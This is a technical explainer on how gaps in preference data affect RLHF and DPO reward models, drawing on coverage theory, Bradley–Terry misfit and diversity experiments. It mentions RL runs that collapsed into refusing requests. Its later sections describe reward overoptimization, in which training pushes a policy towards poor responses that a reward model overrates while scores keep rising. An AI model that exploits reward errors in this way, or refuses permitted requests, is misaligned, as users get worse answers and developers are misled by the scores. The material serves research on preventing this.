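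The developer can **extrapolate the rewards** by assigning each unsupported action either the lowest possible reward or one predicted from the observed rewards, as a reward model does. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) analyses a method between these two options. It averages the rewards observed for each response and subtracts a penalty proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations. A response with 100 observations gets a tenth of the penalty of a response with one. This approach, which theorists call pessimism, can't be applied directly to exact wordings because nearly all of them have N = 0, so a developer would need some other measure of how uncertain each score is.

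**Restrict the policy.** The developer allows the new policy to put at most a small probability on unsupported actions. Nobody has to list those actions to check this, because the average importance weight in the log and the probability of unsupported actions add up to 1 in expectation. For the policy that gives each of the four responses 25%, the weights are 0.25/0.70, 0.25/0.25 and 0.25/0.05, and their average is

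0.70 × 0.357 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.05 × 5 = 0.75

The missing 0.25 is the probability of D. The check is of little use for long responses because their weights vary too much for the average to be reliable. Developers instead rely on the KL penalty to keep the policy close to the reference policy.

Sachdeva and colleagues tested the remedies on credit-card data and on CIFAR10, a set of labelled pictures where the action was to choose a label. They set any action probability below 0.01 to zero, much as truncated sampling does. Plain reweighting got worse as the share of unsupported actions grew, especially when rewards ran from −1 to 0. Extrapolation worked well with a good prediction model, but got worse when the researchers removed some of that model's inputs. Restricting the policy, which they recommend for practical use, worked well on both datasets. On CIFAR10, the policy's accuracy fell only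 from 88.4% to 84.7% as the share of unsupported labels rose from 43% to 81%.

Forbidding unsupported actions did poorly, probably because it often removed the best action. This result may not carry over to language models, because a prompt usually has many good responses, whereas an image has only one correct label and cannot be classified correctly if that label is forbidden.

### The KL penalty preserves the support

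If the penalty is β times the KL divergence, the policy with the highest average score after the penalty has a known formula:

π*(y | x) = πref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The exponential of a finite score is never zero or infinite, so π* gives a response zero probability exactly when the reference policy does, as Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*. They also show that if scores lie between 0 and 1, π* changes a response's probability under the reference policy by at most a factor of e^(1/β) in either direction.

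With approval rates as scores, the original policy as the reference and β = 0.5, the ideal policy for the four responses gives A a probability of 82%, B 16%, C 2% and D 0%. D would stay at zero even if every rater would have approved of it. The penalty protects users from a response about which nothing is known, but it also prevents the policy from learning to produce that response if it is excellent.

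A small but nonzero reference probability gives much less protection. With β = 0.1, the probability of a response can increase by a factor of up to e^10, or about 22,000. Suppose the reference policy produces a response once in a million draws, and the reward model scores it 1 and everything else 0. The ideal policy then produces it about 2% of the time. A developer who collected 300,000 responses to that prompt would probably never have seen it, so the score of 1 could easily be a mistake.

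The formula also uses the reference policy, which may differ from the policy that generated the preference data. If developers sample responses with top-p but compute the KL penalty from the model's untruncated probabilities, a response that raters could never have seen gets only a finite penalty. The same can happen when the preference data come from other companies' models. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) therefore states its condition in terms of the policy that produced the data. Ji and colleagues assume for simplicity that this policy and the reference policy are the same.

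### Scores that no comparison connects

Comparisons can leave a score undetermined even for a response that raters have judged many times. Suppose that, for one prompt, raters often compared A with B and often compared C with D, but nobody compared a response from the first pair with one from the second. A beats B 73% of the time, and C beats D equally often. Both gaps are then 1, and either of these sets of scores fits the data perfectly:

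| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set of scores | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second set of scores | 1 | 0 | 101 | 100 |

Suppose annotators compare response A only with B, and response C only with D. The Bradley–Terry loss then depends only on the score gap within each pair, so adding the same constant to the scores of A and B doesn't change it. The data therefore can't determine how A ranks against C. Enough comparisons of B with C would determine all four scores, up to a constant added to every score. A fifth response that nobody had compared with any other would not appear in the loss, so any score would fit.

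This is true if each response has its own free score. A neural reward model instead computes scores from features that responses share, and those features can connect responses that nobody has compared. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, give an example with three responses and two features:

- The first response has features (1, 0).
- The second has (½, ½).
- The third has (0, 1).

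The score is a weighted sum of the two features, with weights of 1 and 10, so the true scores are 1, 5.5 and 10. (The paper prints the weights in the opposite order, which would make the third response the worst, but its discussion treats that response as the best.) Raters compare only the first two responses, and the model learns that the second is 4.5 points better. The second response has half a unit less of the first feature than the first response does, and half a unit more of the second feature. The third response differs from the second in the same way, so the model correctly predicts that it is another 4.5 points better, even though no rater has seen it.

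In a larger simulation, Song and colleagues described 100 responses with 16 features and generated 10,000 comparisons among 50 of them. The best response was among the other 50, and training still raised its probability. They repeated the simulation with 500 responses and no shared features, using comparisons among only half of the responses. Training raised the average probability of the unseen half, although the comparisons contained no information about their quality.

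The extrapolation's success depends on the weighted sum being the right formula. If people liked the second feature only in moderation, comparing the first two responses would not reveal this.

### Latent positivity

Positivity cannot hold for exact wordings, since nearly all of them are absent from any dataset. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with a weaker condition, latent positivity, which requires only that every combination of the reward-relevant features of a prompt and its two responses has some chance of appearing. If this and their other assumptions hold, people's preference between two new responses equals the average preference among judged pairs with the same features. A new wording of the gluten explanation can then be evaluated even if its probability is 10^−20, because raters have judged many short, plain, correct explanations.

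The condition fails if two features always occur together. Suppose every complete answer in the data is long and every incomplete one is short. Let completeness add c points to the score and length add l points, and suppose complete answers beat incomplete ones by a gap of 1. The data then establish only that c + l = 1. Two explanations fit equally well:

| | Points for completeness | Points for length | Score of a long, complete answer | Score of a short, complete answer |
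|---|---|---|---|---|
| People want completeness and dislike length | 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| People only like length | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use completeness and conciseness as an example of features that rarely occur together in practice, since complete answers often need elaboration. If a dataset has no answers with both features, collecting another million comparisons of the same type would not show whether a short, complete answer is the best response available or no better than an incomplete one.

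If the points simply add up, the developer does not need to observe every combination. The developer could learn the value of length from some long, incomplete answers, then find the value of completeness by subtraction. Latent positivity requires more because features can interact. For example, readers might accept length in a complete answer but find it irritating in an incomplete one. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that their assumptions are sufficient for learning preferences but not strictly necessary.

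One experiment tested a milder version of the problem on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses rated from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and instruction-following. Preference labels came from a formula that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters. The correlation between the two features varied across training sets, and each reward model was tested on new pairs, some with the same correlation as its training data and some with a negative one.

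| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy falls by less than two points from the top row to the bottom on pairs resembling the training data, so a developer who tested only on those pairs might not notice a problem. On pairs where the two features favor different responses, it falls by 6.7 points. The correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63, so ordinary data resemble the third row. Every combination of the features appeared in these training sets, so with enough data the reward models could in principle have separated the two.

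### Global and local coverage

When a response has a low but nonzero probability, theorists measure coverage by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the policy that generated the data. Song and colleagues use two versions of this measure and assume that the reference policy generated the data. Global coverage requires the ratio π(y | x) / πref(y | x) to stay below some constant C for every response and every possible policy π. Local coverage requires this only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference policy.

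Global coverage is a very demanding condition. One possible policy always gives the reference policy's least probable response, so C must be at least 1 divided by that response's probability. There are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, so the least probable one has a probability of at most about 10^-470, and C is at least about 10^470. If truncation sets the probability of even one response to zero, C is infinite.

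Whether a developer needs global or local coverage depends on the training method. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the judged pairs, making chosen responses more probable relative to rejected ones. Unlike standard RLHF, it doesn't use a separate reward model or sample new responses during training. Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee a good policy, while local coverage is enough for RLHF.

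Suppose the reference policy gives two responses 50% each and never produces a third. For a judged pair, the DPO loss depends only on how the ratio between the two probabilities has changed. If training cuts both from 50% to 25%, the ratio and the loss stay the same, and the third response can take the remaining 50%. The policy's KL divergence from the reference is then infinite. Song and colleagues show that DPO can fail this way even when the score it implies for each response the reference policy produces is nearly correct. They find the same problem in a related method, Identity Preference Optimization.

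RLHF avoids this failure because it samples from the current policy throughout training. If the policy drifts towards the third response, that response appears in the samples and the penalty applies. The proof also assumes that the reward model's scores are bounded, since an unlimited score for the third response could outweigh any penalty. Developers usually satisfy this assumption by clipping or normalising scores.

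The guarantee for RLHF is that the trained policy falls short of the ideal one by at most a constant times C × √ε, where C is the local coverage constant and ε is the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's responses. A small ε helps little if C is large, and C can be enormous even when the KL divergence is small, because the KL divergence is an average. Suppose the reference policy gives a response a probability of 10^−10 and the new policy gives it 5%, while all other responses keep their relative probabilities. The KL divergence is only about 0.95, but the response has become 500 million times as probable.

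To test their explanation, Song and colleagues added a KL penalty to DPO, computed on the policy's own unlabelled responses. In a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained to summarise posts, the penalty raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5% and reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49. This hybrid method still did worse than standard RLHF, so coverage probably does not explain all of the advantage of sampling during training.

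### Weaker conditions in later work

Ideally, a method would need good data only about the policy that the developer hopes to match, a condition theorists call single-policy coverage. Song and colleagues conjectured that this is not enough for RLHF with a KL penalty. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, likewise argue that the KL penalty is too weak, and replace it with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the ratio of probabilities instead of its logarithm. For the response that rose from 10^−10 to 5%, the KL divergence was 0.95, but the chi-squared divergence is about 25 million. They prove that DPO, with a small change to use this penalty, can train a policy that competes with any policy that the data cover well.

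Wu and colleagues seem to contradict this by proving that a KL penalty and plain estimates, with no pessimism, are enough under single-policy coverage. Their proof relies on the limit on how much the ideal policy can change any probability, and the data it requires grows with e^(1/β). That factor is modest when the penalty is strong but becomes enormous as the penalty weakens.

Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, constructs a case where plain estimates fail under a weak penalty. One common action makes up half the data and succeeds 75% of the time. The other half consists of many rare actions, each of which appears about once and succeeds 50% of the time. Many of these rare actions look perfect because they succeed on their only trial. A learner that uses the raw averages moves at least half of its probability to them, and on average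 loses at least 9% of the achievable reward range. A pessimistic learner avoids this mistake by discounting the single successes.

The two results are compatible because Liu's case requires β to be less than about 1/35 of the reward range, where the factor in Wu and colleagues' guarantee exceeds 10^15. Liu's learner observes rewards directly, so the result supports Song and colleagues' conjecture but doesn't quite prove it for preference data. Ji and colleagues prove that the pessimistic method's error, under a sufficiently strong penalty, shrinks in proportion to C/(βn), where n is the number of observations and C is the single-policy coverage constant. They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case.

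All these results treat coverage as fixed, but it can improve if developers collect new judgements as they train. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse a version of DPO that samples and labels new responses from the current policy in each round. As the policy gets closer to the ideal one, its responses cover the ideal policy better. The number of comparisons needed for an error of ε grows with ln(1/ε). For any method limited to the starting policy's responses, that number grows with 1/ε² in the worst case. Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore takes about twice as many comparisons with fresh sampling and, in the worst case, 100 times as many without it.

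Fresh sampling still depends on the starting policy. Both figures are multiplied by a measure of how well that policy covers the ideal one, and the first batch must be large enough to point training in the right direction. Every policy in Kim and colleagues' analysis is also a reweighted version of the starting policy, so a response that starts with zero probability remains at zero however many rounds the developers run.

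## How absent responses change the scores of judged ones

Responses that raters never saw can change the score of a response they have judged thousands of times. A Bradley–Terry score summarises how a response did against the others it was compared with, and the generating policy determines which those are. The choice of comparisons matters whenever the Bradley–Terry model is misspecified, meaning that no set of scores reproduces people's actual preferences. The problem can arise even if the data are missing at random (MAR) and every response has a probability above zero.

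### Predicted and observed win rates

Suppose raters compare pairs drawn independently from a policy π, the data are unlimited, and each response has its own free score. Write P(y beats z) for the share of raters who prefer y to z. If training raises r(y) slightly, the expected Bradley–Terry loss on that pair changes at the rate

σ( r(y) − r(z) ) − P(y beats z)

This is the predicted win rate minus the actual one, so raising the score reduces the loss if the model underrates y against z, and increases it if the model overrates y. At the best fit, these effects cancel out across all of y's rivals, weighted by how often y meets each of them:

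sum over z of π(z) × σ( r(y) − r(z) ) = sum over z of π(z) × P(y beats z)

Each response's predicted win rate against sampled rivals therefore equals its observed win rate. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace this condition to the mathematician Zermelo, who found it before Bradley and Terry did so independently. The scores thus rank responses by win rate, if a response compared with a copy of itself gets half a win. Voting theorists call this ranking the Borda count.

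If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, there are true scores r* for which P(y beats z) = σ( r*(y) − r*(z) ) for every pair. These scores make the two sides of the condition equal term by term, whatever the weights π(z). If comparisons link all the responses, these are the only scores that fit, up to an added constant. The responses chosen for comparison then affect only the precision of the scores, which is why adaptive sampling was ignorable under a correct model. If the model is wrong, the two sides match only on average, with weights set by the policy.

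### Three responses that no scores can fit

Suppose that, for one prompt, A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and A beats C 50% of the time. The first two rates require score gaps of 0.41 and 2.20. A would then score 2.60 above C, which implies that A beats C 93% of the time instead of the actual 50%.

These preferences can arise even if every rater is consistent. This happens if half the raters rank the responses A, B, C, another 40% rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 10% rank them C, A, B.

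If the policy never produces C, only the comparison of A with B counts, and A scores ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, above B. Now suppose that 80% of samples are C and 10% each are A and B. With C's score set to 0 and the other two written as a and b, the conditions for A and B are

0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × σ(a − b) + 0.8 × σ(a) = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.51

0.1 × σ(b − a) + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.8 × σ(b) = 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.81

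The solution is a = 0.21 and b = 1.72, so B now scores 1.51 above A. The table shows how the scores change with the share of C when A and B split the rest equally.

| Share of samples that are C | Score of A minus score of B | Predicted chance that A beats B | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.41 | 60% | 60% |
| 20% | 0 | 50% | 60% |
| 33% | −0.28 | 43% | 60% |
| 80% | −1.51 | 18% | 60% |

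In the last row, the model predicts A's overall win rate correctly because two errors cancel out. It underestimates A's win rate against B by 42 percentage points and overestimates its win rate against C by 5, but A is compared with C eight times as often as with B.

Raters who see A and B prefer A 60% of the time in every row, and so would the raters who never saw that pair. The data are therefore not MNAR, because the recorded judgements accurately represent the missing ones. An analyst who tabulated the results pair by pair would get all three rates right, apart from sampling error. The error arises when the reward model replaces the three rates with scores that cannot reproduce them.

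A developer who knows the propensities could reweight the comparisons to imitate any mix of A, B and C, provided the policy produced all three, but would still have to choose the mix. That choice affects the scores, because B looks better if the alternative is usually C, and A looks better if the alternative is usually B.

### A reward that changes with the policy

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* proves that if the best-fitting scores under one policy mispredict even one pair of responses, another policy with the same support has different best-fitting scores. The proof takes a mispredicted pair, y and z, and constructs a policy that produces z more often and every other response half as often. Under the original policy, other errors offset the error on this pair. The new policy gives that error more weight and the others less, so they no longer cancel and the old scores are no longer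 the best fit.

As a result, a reward model can become outdated in repeated rounds of training even if people's preferences stay the same. Suppose the first policy produces 80% C, and developers train it on the scores above with a KL penalty of β = 0.4. The ideal new policy produces 88% B, 10% C and 2% A. If the developers then fit a new reward model only to comparisons of the new policy's responses, A scores above B because C's share has fallen below 20%. The second round of training will therefore push the policy away from B and towards A.

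Near-duplicates have a similar effect, since ten paraphrases of C count as ten rivals. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) tested this with descriptions of Paris written by a language model, which also imitated raters who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A standard reward model gave romance the highest average score, but adding near-duplicates to the data put art first.

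Their remedy weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Near-duplicates then share one weight, and in the Paris test the scores barely changed. Halpern and colleagues point out that the result still depends on how developers measure the distance between responses. If A, B and C each got a third of the weight, B would score 0.28 above A however often each response appeared. But if the policy never produces C, no response can receive C's weight, and A again scores higher than B, by 0.41.

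### How well one score fits real preferences

The preferences in the example are unusually hard to fit, but a reversal can happen without an even contest or a cycle. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives a case in which A beats both B and C about 60% of the time, and B beats C about 88% of the time. If all three pairs are equally common, the fitted scores put B above A, even though A usually beats B. Xing's explanation is that raters notice some differences more easily than others. They may spot C's faults when C is next to B but miss them when it is next to A.

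Xing tested whether any set of scores, one per model, could have produced the win rates in 15,001 decisive Chatbot Arena votes on 74 pairs of models, drawn from 32 language models. Simulated votes from the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model showed a misfit as large as the real one less than 1% of the time, so the misfit is statistically significant, but it is small. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, and part of that is sampling noise. The A, B, C example loses about 0.10 bits when the three responses are equally common, or 30 times as much.

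When Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, the misfit on the same pairs was no longer significant at the 5% level. The Arena votes cover many prompts and compare models rather than individual responses, so the misfit for a particular prompt could be larger or smaller.

A neural reward model can add a further misfit because its parameters tie the scores of different responses together. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem about reward models that compute a weighted sum of fixed features. For some sets of responses and raters, such a model scores one response below another even though every rater prefers the first. A model with a free score for each response could not do this on a full set of comparisons, because the response that every rater prefers would also have the higher win rate.

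### Picking a favourite from a longer list

Rival responses can distort a response's score even more when raters pick one favourite from several. The usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model makes each response's chance of being picked proportional to e^r. It therefore assumes that the odds between two responses don't depend on what else is on the list, an assumption economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

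In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption with the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 usually gave a concise answer, and GPT-4 a longer and more informative one. GPT-4 also simulated the raters, with instructions to look for an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30% of the time. Each list in one training set had one answer from each model, while each list in the other had one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4.

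The simulated raters chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time in both the pairs and the lists of four. The reward model trained on pairs almost always scored GPT-4's answers higher. The one trained on lists tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher, and its accuracy on new pairs fell below 50%.

Vote splitting explains the reversal. The three informative answers share 70% of the picks, or about 23% each, while the concise answer gets 30%. To match those figures, the model must score the concise answer ln(0.30/0.233), or about 0.25, higher than each informative one. With one answer of each kind, it scores the informative answer ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, higher than the concise one.

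Xu and colleagues also show that a policy that already favours popular responses makes the problem worse. In their analysis, each rater likes one of two kinds of response and picks at random among those of that kind. If the policy produces the more popular kind 80% of the time and raters choose from four responses, the reward model ranks that kind first only if at least 66% of raters like it. If raters choose from two responses, the same formula gives a threshold of 50%, whatever share of each kind the policy produces.

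They suggest that converting each choice into several pairwise comparisons might help, but this depends on what the raters report. If raters name only a favourite, the concise answer beats three rivals 30% of the time, and an informative answer beats it 70% of the time. The concise answer therefore still comes out ahead, averaging 0.9 wins per list against a combined 0.7 for the informative answers. If raters rank all four responses, as the InstructGPT contractors did, the informative answers win 70% of their comparisons with the concise one.

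### Comparing two responses directly

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* proposes replacing the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and returns the probability that a person prefers the first. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the best prediction for each sampled pair is the share of raters who prefer the first response. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, the best prediction for that pair is 60%, whether a third response, C, makes up 1% or 80% of the samples.

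Developers then look for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent. In the example, without a KL penalty, such a policy can answer A every time, or answer C up to 20% of the time and A otherwise. It never answers B, which the reward model ranked first when C was common.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) find a similar advantage for Nash learning when users have different tastes. Their paper, *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compares users' average benefit under the best possible policy with their average benefit under the policy each method produces. With unlimited comparisons, Nash learning's worst-case loss has a limit however developers sample the pairs, but RLHF's has none if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently. These worst-case results do not show how much an ordinary RLHF policy loses.

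This independence from sampling also holds only in the ideal case. "Nash Learning from Human Feedback" notes that, with finite data or an approximate model, the learned preferences may still depend on which responses the policy produced, because the model is more accurate where it has more data. If 80% of samples are C and 10% each are A and B, only 2% of pairs compare A with B. A thousand pairs would include about 20 such comparisons, and the estimate of 60% would have a standard error of 11 percentage points.

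A preference model learns only about pairs that raters could have seen. If the policy never produces C, the preference model has to extrapolate to it, as a reward model does.

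## Experiments on responses left out of preference data

Researchers can measure the harm from missing responses by changing which responses get judged while keeping the prompts and the source of the labels the same. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) did this for responses that express different values. Their example is a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If the model nearly always writes secular replies, raters only choose between those, and researchers can't tell from the choices who wanted a religious one.

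### What people chose when the options varied

The study, conducted mainly at Meta, uses two dimensions on which people's values differ around the world. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and respect for authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as autonomy and diversity.

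The polling firm YouGov recruited 3,000 adults each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each of the 15,000 participants saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and picked a favourite from four responses. One was the ordinary response from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The researchers had chosen the other three to differ in values, with one at each end of a dimension and a balanced one in between. Like the random songs in the LaunchCast study, these three responses let people judge options they would seldom have seen in normal use.

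Participants picked the ordinary response 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Random picking would give 25%. These results fit the third premise of the argument from recommender systems, that responses a model doesn't usually give tend to be less popular than those it does. Still, participants in every country picked one of the other responses at least 39% of the time.

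To compare individuals, Zhang, Milli and colleagues excluded choices of the ordinary response and averaged the values expressed in each person's remaining choices. People differed widely within every country. The researchers also had 21 language models answer the same prompts. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values, and only 41% of people matched or exceeded the models' lowest scores on both dimensions.

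The 41% is a rough figure because each person saw about 14 prompts on these two dimensions. An American who chose the ordinary response at the average rate would have only five or six choices left to determine both scores, so chance alone would spread people's scores out considerably.

The results on candidate responses don't depend on those individual scores. Zhang, Milli and colleagues sampled four responses to each prompt, the usual maximum in preference collection, and had another model, GPT-4o, judge which values each expressed. Averaged across the models, only 15% of the sets of four included a response expressing traditional values, and 30% included one expressing survival values. These percentages are approximate because GPT-4o agreed with the researchers' own labels 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the language and the dimension.

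Changing the temperature did not reliably help, since replies can differ in most of their words and still reflect the same values.

The researchers got much better results when they had a single model write all four responses together, with the instruction to "generate four responses that represent diverse values". The instruction named no particular values, but the share of sets with a traditional response rose to 60%, and the share with a survival-value response to 53%. They call this method negatively correlated sampling because including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely in the same set.

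Independent sampling would need many more responses to do as well. If every prompt had the same chance of producing a traditional response, a rate of 15% per set would mean about 4% per response, and a developer would need 23 responses per prompt to reach 60%. The real number is probably higher, because the chance varies between prompts and extra samples rarely help on prompts where the model almost never writes a traditional response.

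### Training on more varied candidates

Zhang, Milli and colleagues then tested whether the missing variety affects what a model can learn. They took 5,463 training prompts from PRISM, a public preference dataset that focuses on topics where people's values differ, and prepared three sets of candidates for them:

- four responses sampled independently from one Llama model
- the original PRISM responses, sampled independently from 21 models
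- four responses that the Llama model wrote together when asked for diverse values

GPT-4o stood in for human raters and, for each of the four values, picked the candidate that best expressed it, so the researchers knew exactly which preference the training was supposed to teach. They trained two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, in three ways: imitating the chosen responses, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), and a form of reinforcement learning. GPT-4o then compared each trained model's responses with the original model's on 608 new prompts. A win rate of 50% means training had no visible effect.

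The table averages the win rates over the three training methods and two model sizes.

| Value that the judge preferred | One model, independent samples | 21 models, independent samples | One model, asked for diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51% | 51% | 61% |
| Traditional | 52% | 56% | 78% |
| Self-expression | 56% | 56% | 80% |
| Survival | 52% | 62% | 81% |

Individual win rates with diverse candidates ranged from 55% to 96%, and two-thirds fell between 70% and 90%. Using 21 models instead of one helped somewhat with traditional and survival values, but much less than asking one model for diverse candidates did.

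Diverse candidates also helped with secular-rational and self-expression values, which the models already favoured, because a comparison can show a preference only if the candidates differ. If all four candidates are equally secular, GPT-4o has no basis for picking one. The researchers broke ties at random, so many labels in the less varied sets were probably close to random.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues also tried showing the models ten chosen responses as examples, without training. The gains were smaller and less consistent. For survival values, the smaller model won 43% of comparisons after seeing diverse examples and 49% after seeing examples from the 21 models.

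In the reinforcement learning comparison, some models with the less varied candidates collapsed into refusing requests or answering "no" to almost everything, so the researchers often gave those runs a stronger KL penalty, which pulls win rates towards 50%. The stronger penalty doesn't explain the whole difference in win rates. When the smaller model learned traditional values, the penalty was the same for both sets of candidates from the single Llama model, but the win rate was 51% with independent samples and 83% with diverse ones.

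None of these methods trains a separate reward model. DPO comes closest because it fits the Bradley–Terry model to pairs of chosen and rejected responses. Its average win rate was 55% with independent samples from one model, 58% with 21 models and 81% with diverse candidates.

The results with independent samples were poor because the data lacked contrast between values, which is close to a failure of latent positivity. Reweighting would help little, because a few traditional responses would have to represent all the absent ones. The poor results can't be due to judgements that are missing not at random (MNAR), because GPT-4o judged every set it received, and how it would judge a response didn't affect whether the response was in the set.

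GPT-4o both labelled the training data and evaluated the finished models. This is a reasonable way to test whether a preference can be learned from a set of candidates, because any errors the judge makes are part of the preference being taught, but it doesn't test whether religious people would like the model trained on traditional values. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence against ordinary sampling is stronger than their evidence for the remedy. They asked for diverse values and then measured values, so the same instruction may help less with preferences about jargon or accuracy.

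### Collecting human judgements of diverse candidates

The same team used this method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five survey countries. In the first turn of each conversation, people chose among one ordinary response and three responses written together for diversity. In later turns, the model wrote all four together.

For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people chose from the same four responses, so a developer can see whether they disagree. Most preference datasets have only one annotator per prompt, which makes it hard to tell a difference in taste from a careless label.

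Selection bias among the annotators remains a problem. They needed some English to read the instructions, and people over 55 had trouble with the software. The dataset can therefore include a traditional response but lack the judgements of many people who would have liked it.

When candidates are written together, each response depends on those written before it, so the simple formula for a pair's propensity, which assumes two independent draws, no longer holds. The instruction also changes which responses are compared with each other, which can change a response's score if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang's worst-case result for RLHF is another reason not to rely only on pairs that are not drawn independently. A developer who wants to estimate how people would choose between ordinary responses should also collect some independent pairs.

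### High scores for unfamiliar responses

Even when raters judge diverse candidates, a reward model will still have to score responses unlike any in its training data. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, found that three leading reward models, the largest with 340 billion parameters, gave high scores to some poor responses far from their training data. Some of these responses had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle.

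Two reward models trained on the same comparisons in a different order should agree where the data are informative, so disagreement between them may be a warning sign that the data are uninformative about a response. Bukharin and colleagues tested this in a simulation in which a large reward model supplied the "true" quality of each response and two smaller ones learned from its preferences. On unfamiliar responses, the correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.70, so disagreement accounted for about half of the variation in quality. The correlation was −0.05 on ordinary samples.

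Disagreement is therefore useful for flagging responses that may be badly overrated, but not for ranking ordinary ones. Subtracting it from every score would mostly add noise. The study also looked specifically for failures, so its results don't show what proportion of all unsampled responses a reward model would overrate.

Bukharin and colleagues then retrained the reward models with about 1,000 additional comparisons per round. Each comparison paired an unfamiliar response with an ordinary one, with the ordinary one labelled as better. With the retrained models, policy training could run for about three times as many steps before scores and quality diverged.

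No person judged the added pairs, so the researchers filled in the judgements by assuming that an unfamiliar response with a high score and strong disagreement is worse than an ordinary one. The simulation supports this as a general rule, but it could be wrong for a response that is both unusual and excellent. The reward model would then learn to penalise one that people would have liked.

### Why training finds the errors

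A reward model can score almost all of a policy's responses accurately and still make the policy much worse, because training increases the probability of any response that scores highly, even when the score is too high.

Suppose 99.9% of a policy's responses have a true quality of 1 and a score of 1. The remaining 0.1% are of an unfamiliar kind, with a true quality of 0 and a score of 3. On average, scores are too high by only 0.003, so a test on ordinary samples would find almost nothing wrong. The ideal policy under a KL penalty, which reweights responses by e^(score/β), would change as follows:

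| Strength of the penalty, β | Share of unfamiliar responses | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.7% | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 1.10 | 0.95 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 2.50 | 0.25 |

With the weakest penalty, the average score rises to 2.5 times its original value while the average quality falls by 75%. Developers who watched only the scores would think training was going well.

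Underrating a response does much less harm than overrating one. If a rare kind of response had a true quality of 3 and a score of 0, training would make it even rarer. Users would miss excellent responses, but they almost never received them before training.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, derive a general formula for how errors at different scores affect the trained policy. They assume that the scores of the starting policy's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and so are the true qualities. Write q(u) for the true quality of responses with score u. The average quality after training is then

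average quality = ∫ q(u) e^(u/β) du / ∫ e^(u/β) du

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The factor e^(u/β) grows quickly with the score, so errors among high-scoring responses matter most. With β = 0.1, the top tenth of scores gets 63% of the new policy's probability.

Suppose a reward model ranks the worse half of responses correctly and the better half in reverse. As the penalty weakens, the trained policy's win rate against the starting policy rises from 50% to about 63%, because training removes the worst responses. It then falls back towards 50%, because the policy concentrates on middling responses, which the reward model scores highest.

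The formula assumes that equally good responses get equal scores, so it leaves out some errors that matter for unfamiliar responses. For example, a reward model might give a high score to one poor response and a low score to another that is just as poor but written in a familiar style.

These errors do not require MNAR data either. In the example with two kinds of response, only about one pair in 500 from the starting policy would contain both kinds. If raters judged every such pair honestly, their judgements would be unbiased, but the reward model might have too few of them to learn from.

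### Judging the policy's own responses

Collecting new judgements during training makes such errors easier to find, because the responses that most need judging are often the ones the current policy has started to produce. After training with β = 0.25, about 38 of every 100 pairs from the new policy would contain one response of each kind. Raters would prefer the ordinary response in most of these pairs, and training the reward model on their judgements would soon correct the error.

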